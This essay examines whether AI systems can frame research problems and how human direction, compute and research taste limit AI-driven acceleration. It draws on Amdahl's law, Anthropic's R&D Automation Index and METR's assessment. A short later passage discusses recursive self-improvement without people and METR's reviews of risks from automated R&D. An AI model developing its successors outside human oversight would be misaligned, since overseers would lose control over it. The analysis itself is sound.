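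On the other reading, frameworks emerge from attempts to solve problems, so a system that solves enough problems will also produce frameworks. The history of mathematics offers some support. The classes in step 3 of the Erdős counterexample go back to Ernst Kummer, who found in the 1840s that unique factorisation fails in some number systems. He invented "ideal numbers" to restore it, largely because he wanted to solve problems about whole numbers. A reader in 1850 could easily have taken ideal numbers for a technical trick, but about 25 years after Kummer invented them, Richard Dedekind turned them into the modern concept of an ideal, which became a foundation of algebra.

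It is therefore too early to expect much evidence for the second reading. But a framework should help with more than the problem it came from, and the first signs from the Erdős counterexample are mixed. Mathematicians quickly took up the construction, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) refined its numbers within weeks. Sawin tried to extend it to the number of different distances and to points in three dimensions, but found serious obstacles in both cases.

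AI systems might also produce fewer frameworks than people who solve the same problems, because they have less need to keep proofs short. Suppose a proof needs 50 variants of a 100-line argument. Writing them all out takes 5,000 lines, but a general concept that covers every case might take 100 lines to develop and two more for each use, or 200 in total. A person has a strong incentive to find the concept, but a system that can write 60,000 pages can manage without it. Developers could restore some of the incentive by rewarding shorter proofs.

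If a long proof contains a useful concept, people may be able to extract it. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has tried this with the chess program AlphaZero, according to 72news.ru's summary of a book excerpt from *MIT Technology Review*. She selected concepts in AlphaZero that seemed new to people and checked that a weaker network could learn them. She then showed grandmasters positions where AlphaZero had used them. The grandmasters got better at solving such positions, and their comments suggested that they partly understood the ideas. Kim warns that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science, where researchers also have to explain a method to their colleagues. In mathematics, researchers could run a similar test by teaching a lemma from the Riemann proof to students or weaker models and seeing whether it helps them prove something else.

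Gowers expects the gap to close soon. He guesses that AI will become very good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions, but he doesn't argue for this in detail. In its May announcement, OpenAI instead assumed that people choose the problems that matter and decide which questions to pursue next. By November, the Physical Superintelligence team saw AI's next task as formulating ambitious new questions of its own, according to 72news.ru.

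## How much does the pace of research depend on the answer?

If people keep framing the problems, research can't go faster than they can frame them. How much this slows research depends on what share of the work is human direction and how much AI systems speed up the rest.

### A speed limit from human direction

Computer engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. The same reasoning applies to research. Suppose a project used to take one unit of time and a share $h$ of that time went on human direction, such as choosing the question and the approach. If AI makes everything else $k$ times faster, the project now takes $h + (1-h)/k$, so the speed-up is

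$$\frac{1}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{k}}$$

With $h = 5\%$ and $k = 10$, this is $1/(0.05 + 0.095) \approx 6.9$. However large $k$ becomes, the speed-up can never exceed $1/h$:

| Human direction | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |

The dispute about framing therefore matters more as execution improves. Suppose AI also halved the time needed for direction in the 5% case. If the rest of the work were ten times faster, the overall speed-up would rise only from 6.9 to 8.3. If the rest were a hundred times faster, it would rise from 16.8 to 29, because direction would otherwise take up 84% of the remaining time.

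The formula describes how long one project takes, but a researcher can also direct some projects while agents carry out others. If each project needs only 5% of the time she used to spend on it, and she has enough agents, she can direct 20 projects in the time she once spent on one. The ceiling of 20 is the same, but she can reach it even if each agent works no faster than she did. Anthropic expects something similar if its staff spend most of their time setting direction, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, since each person would then steer far more work than before.

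### What researchers expected in 2024

The size of the human share is hard to estimate. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in the field. High-level planning took relatively little of their time but was crucial to a project's productivity. Coding and debugging often took much longer and looked easier to automate. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on such tasks rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results.

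They disagreed about how much this would help. Two expected that within five years agents would carry out experiments from a plain-language description, which might automate half or more of their own work. Another called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. If automating half the work cut its time to zero and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast.

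The optimists' predictions turned out to be more accurate. By June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, while large gaps remained in choosing goals. The interviewees had expected automation in this order, but both views predict that framing will be automated last.

The time spent choosing a research question is also a poor measure of how much the choice matters. A researcher who spends a day choosing a bad question can waste the following year. In a calculation based on Amdahl's law, that year counts as a finished project like any other.

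### What the formula leaves out

Faster execution can create more work for the people in charge. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human code review became a bottleneck. The company also has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue. If extra checking doubled the time people spend from 5% to 10% of the original total, the speed-up with $k = 10$ would fall from 6.9 to 5.1, and the ceiling from 20 to 10.

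Some of that checking can be automated too. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Where ideas can be scored reliably, agents can also try many of them instead of waiting for a person to choose a good one. The human share could therefore rise or fall.

A shortage of computation could be the tighter limit. Imagine a project with 5% human direction, 30% waiting for training runs that better coding can't shorten, and 65% other work that becomes ten times faster. The speed-up is

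$$\frac{1}{0.05 + 0.30 + 0.065} \approx 2.4$$

If an AI system directed the research instantly, this would rise only to 2.7. But if better choices halved the number of training runs, it would rise to 3.8 even with a person still directing the research. When computation is scarce, good taste is valuable mainly because it reduces the number of experiments needed. The compute multiplier in Sherburn's TasteVal measures this kind of saving.

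### Research taste in a forecasting model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, built the same idea into a forecasting model published in December 2025. In the model, the pace of AI research depends on how many experiments a company can run and how much it learns from each one. Computation and coding determine the number of experiments. Research taste, which includes setting directions, choosing experiments and interpreting results, determines how much the company learns from each. The model assumes that AI systems' taste improves with effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms.

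How quickly the model then moves from automated coding to superhuman AI researchers depends heavily on how good the systems' taste is when coding becomes automatic, and how fast it improves afterwards. A simplified version shows why. Let $S$ be the efficiency of AI software, and keep the number of experiments constant. Suppose that taste grows in proportion to $S^m$, while further improvements become harder to find in proportion to $S^\beta$. The growth rate of $S$ is then proportional to

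$$\frac{S^m}{S^\beta} = S^{\,m-\beta}$$

If $m$ is larger than $\beta$, every improvement speeds up the next one, even without more experiments. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity". With $m = 0.75$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, a tenfold gain in efficiency makes further progress 1.8 times as fast. If people still supply the taste and theirs doesn't improve, $m$ is zero, and the same tenfold gain slows progress to about a third of its earlier pace. More computation could offset the slowdown, but better taste would no longer help produce still better taste.

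These exponents are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well, so the model is more useful for identifying the assumptions behind a forecast than for finding the right date. It also doesn't require AI systems to invent paradigms, since much of "taste" in the model is choosing and interpreting experiments. Someone could hold the structural view about new frameworks, expect AI systems to keep getting better at choosing experiments, and still forecast very fast progress.

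### Is incremental progress enough?

Anthropic argues that AI development would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good research taste. Ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart. In between, developers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this work.

In one of its regular tests, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that these gains depend on how much room for improvement the original program left.

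The same caution applies to research as a whole, because new frameworks often determine how much improvement is possible. Suppose each new framework in a field offers ten years of incremental gains at human speed, and a new one arrives every ten years. Agents working ten times faster would make those gains in one year and then have little to do for nine. People would benefit from the results sooner, but at the end of the decade the field would be no further ahead than it would have been without the agents.

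This reply is weaker if faster work also leads to new frameworks sooner. A field that works through its puzzles faster should find the anomalies that lead to a Kuhnian crisis sooner. The gains from a framework can also last a long time. Developers are still improving models based on the transformer, which dates from 2017. Anthropic's argument is therefore persuasive for forecasts of a few years, at least in AI research, where many experiments are quick and easy to score. Over several decades, the supply of new frameworks could matter much more.

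### What the laboratories count

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, and the company says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

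Anthropic published a more detailed measure the same month. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

- At AL3, Claude collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, Claude "leads", doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
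- At AL5, Claude would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

This rapid change in who does the work is weak evidence about who frames the problems. A task at AL4 begins with somebody else's prompt, so Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research without ever posing a question of its own. The two views disagree about the step from AL4 to AL5, and the index has recorded no such step so far.

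The figures are also self-reported. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Even an accurate share would not show how much faster research is going, since Claude might save an hour on one task it leads and a month on another.

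### An outside estimate of the speed-up

The best evidence on the pace of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

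Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the benchmark tasks have answers that are easy to check, so the benchmarks may overstate progress on messier work.

People still direct most of this research. Anthropic's staff told METR that their progress comes mainly from people working with AI assistance rather than from AI working fully autonomously, though METR sees signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

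If METR is right, AI can greatly accelerate research while people still choose the questions, as Anthropic's argument about incremental progress implies. But a doubling of the pace doesn't show how much acceleration is possible. By Amdahl's law, a doubling requires only that people's direction made up less than half of the original work, so the maximum speedup could be just above 2x or it could be 100x.

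Employees give much higher estimates. In informal polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right, and AI had not also sped up direction, then direction took up at most a twelfth of their time before AI, or about 8%. Human direction alone would then not explain why the company is moving only twice as fast. Scarce computation might explain it, or the remaining improvements may be harder to find.

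The simplest explanation is that the employees are overestimating. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, and its own experiments support that view. METR (2026) reports that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used early-2025 AI tools. In a later experiment, returning developers took about 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% less, but both results were consistent with no gain. METR suspects that the true gain was larger, because the experiment may have missed the developers and tasks that would have benefited most. Neither experiment tested the models that Anthropic's staff were using in October 2026.

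Outsiders can't check METR's assessment properly either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, which makes them more credible than a company's own claims, but readers have to trust METR's judgment.

METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without people, less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that framing will not become the bottleneck, which contradicts the structural view.

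The pace of research could become unsafe even if humans keep a lasting role in it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objected that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

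### More papers on fewer topics

Outside the AI laboratories, faster research doesn't seem to mean broader research. 虎嗅网's *AI for Science最难学会的，是换一个问题* (2026) describes a 2026 *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. The study found that scientists who use AI tools publish more papers, receive more citations and become project leaders earlier. But with the adoption of AI, the range of topics scientists study collectively shrank by 4.63%, and interaction between scientists fell by 22%. The suggested reason is that AI helps most in fields with plenty of data, mature questions and clear standards of success, so researchers gather there.

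Scientists chose these topics themselves, and much of the AI used in so many papers must be older than today's research agents. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether an AI system can frame a problem. It does suggest that having people choose the questions won't guarantee a wide range of them, because people may prefer questions that their tools can answer, as in Schwartz's search for Claude-shaped problems.

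It is harder to say whether AI caused the narrowing. Scientists choose whether to use AI, and those with more money or larger teams, who would probably have published more anyway, may adopt it sooner. The narrowing could also have come first. If a field is already converging on a few topics with large datasets, its researchers have more reason to use machine learning.

Following the same scientists before and after they adopt AI would remove some of these differences, but a scientist might adopt it because she has just moved to a popular topic. A stronger test would give a random half of the applicants access to an AI system and compare the topics the two groups choose over the next few years. Without such a test, the proposed mechanism is plausible but unproven.

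Science may also have been moving in this direction long before AI. Li, Lin and Wu (2024), in *AI speeds up science, but scientists should guide its direction*, argue that science is organised to solve problems rather than to conceive new ideas. They distinguish between papers that combine existing knowledge in unusual ways and papers that displace earlier work on the same question. To find the second kind, they use an index based on later citations:

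$$D = \frac{a - b}{a + b + c}$$

Here $a$ is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, $b$ is the number that cite both, and $c$ is the number that cite only its references. If these numbers are 40, 10 and 50, then $D = 0.3$. A positive score means that more later papers cite the paper without its references than with them.

Among about 41 million papers published from 1965 to 2020, the share with a positive $D$ fell from 50% to 20%, while the share that combined sources from unusual pairs of journals rose from 35% to 55%. Li and colleagues predict that adding AI without changing how science is organised will speed up the decline in displacement. They reason that a larger memory helps with combining ideas, but forgetting helps with replacing them.

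Part of the decline may come from how the index is calculated. Reference lists have grown longer since 1965, so a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of a paper's references. This increases $b$ and lowers $D$ even if the ideas are just as original. The data end in 2020, before scientists had today's language models, so the claim about AI is a prediction rather than a finding.

The organisation of science could also have the opposite effect. Li and colleagues note that individuals and small teams are more likely to produce work that displaces earlier ideas, while large teams are better at combining ideas. If agents let one scientist do work that used to need twenty, more scientists could pursue ideas that no large team would support.

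However, large programmes may get most of the agents. *The Industrialization of Research* discusses the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that aims to double scientific productivity within ten years. Its priorities include energy, materials and biology but not climate science. Research outside such a programme will be slower and harder to fund, so other questions can fall behind even if nobody forbids them.
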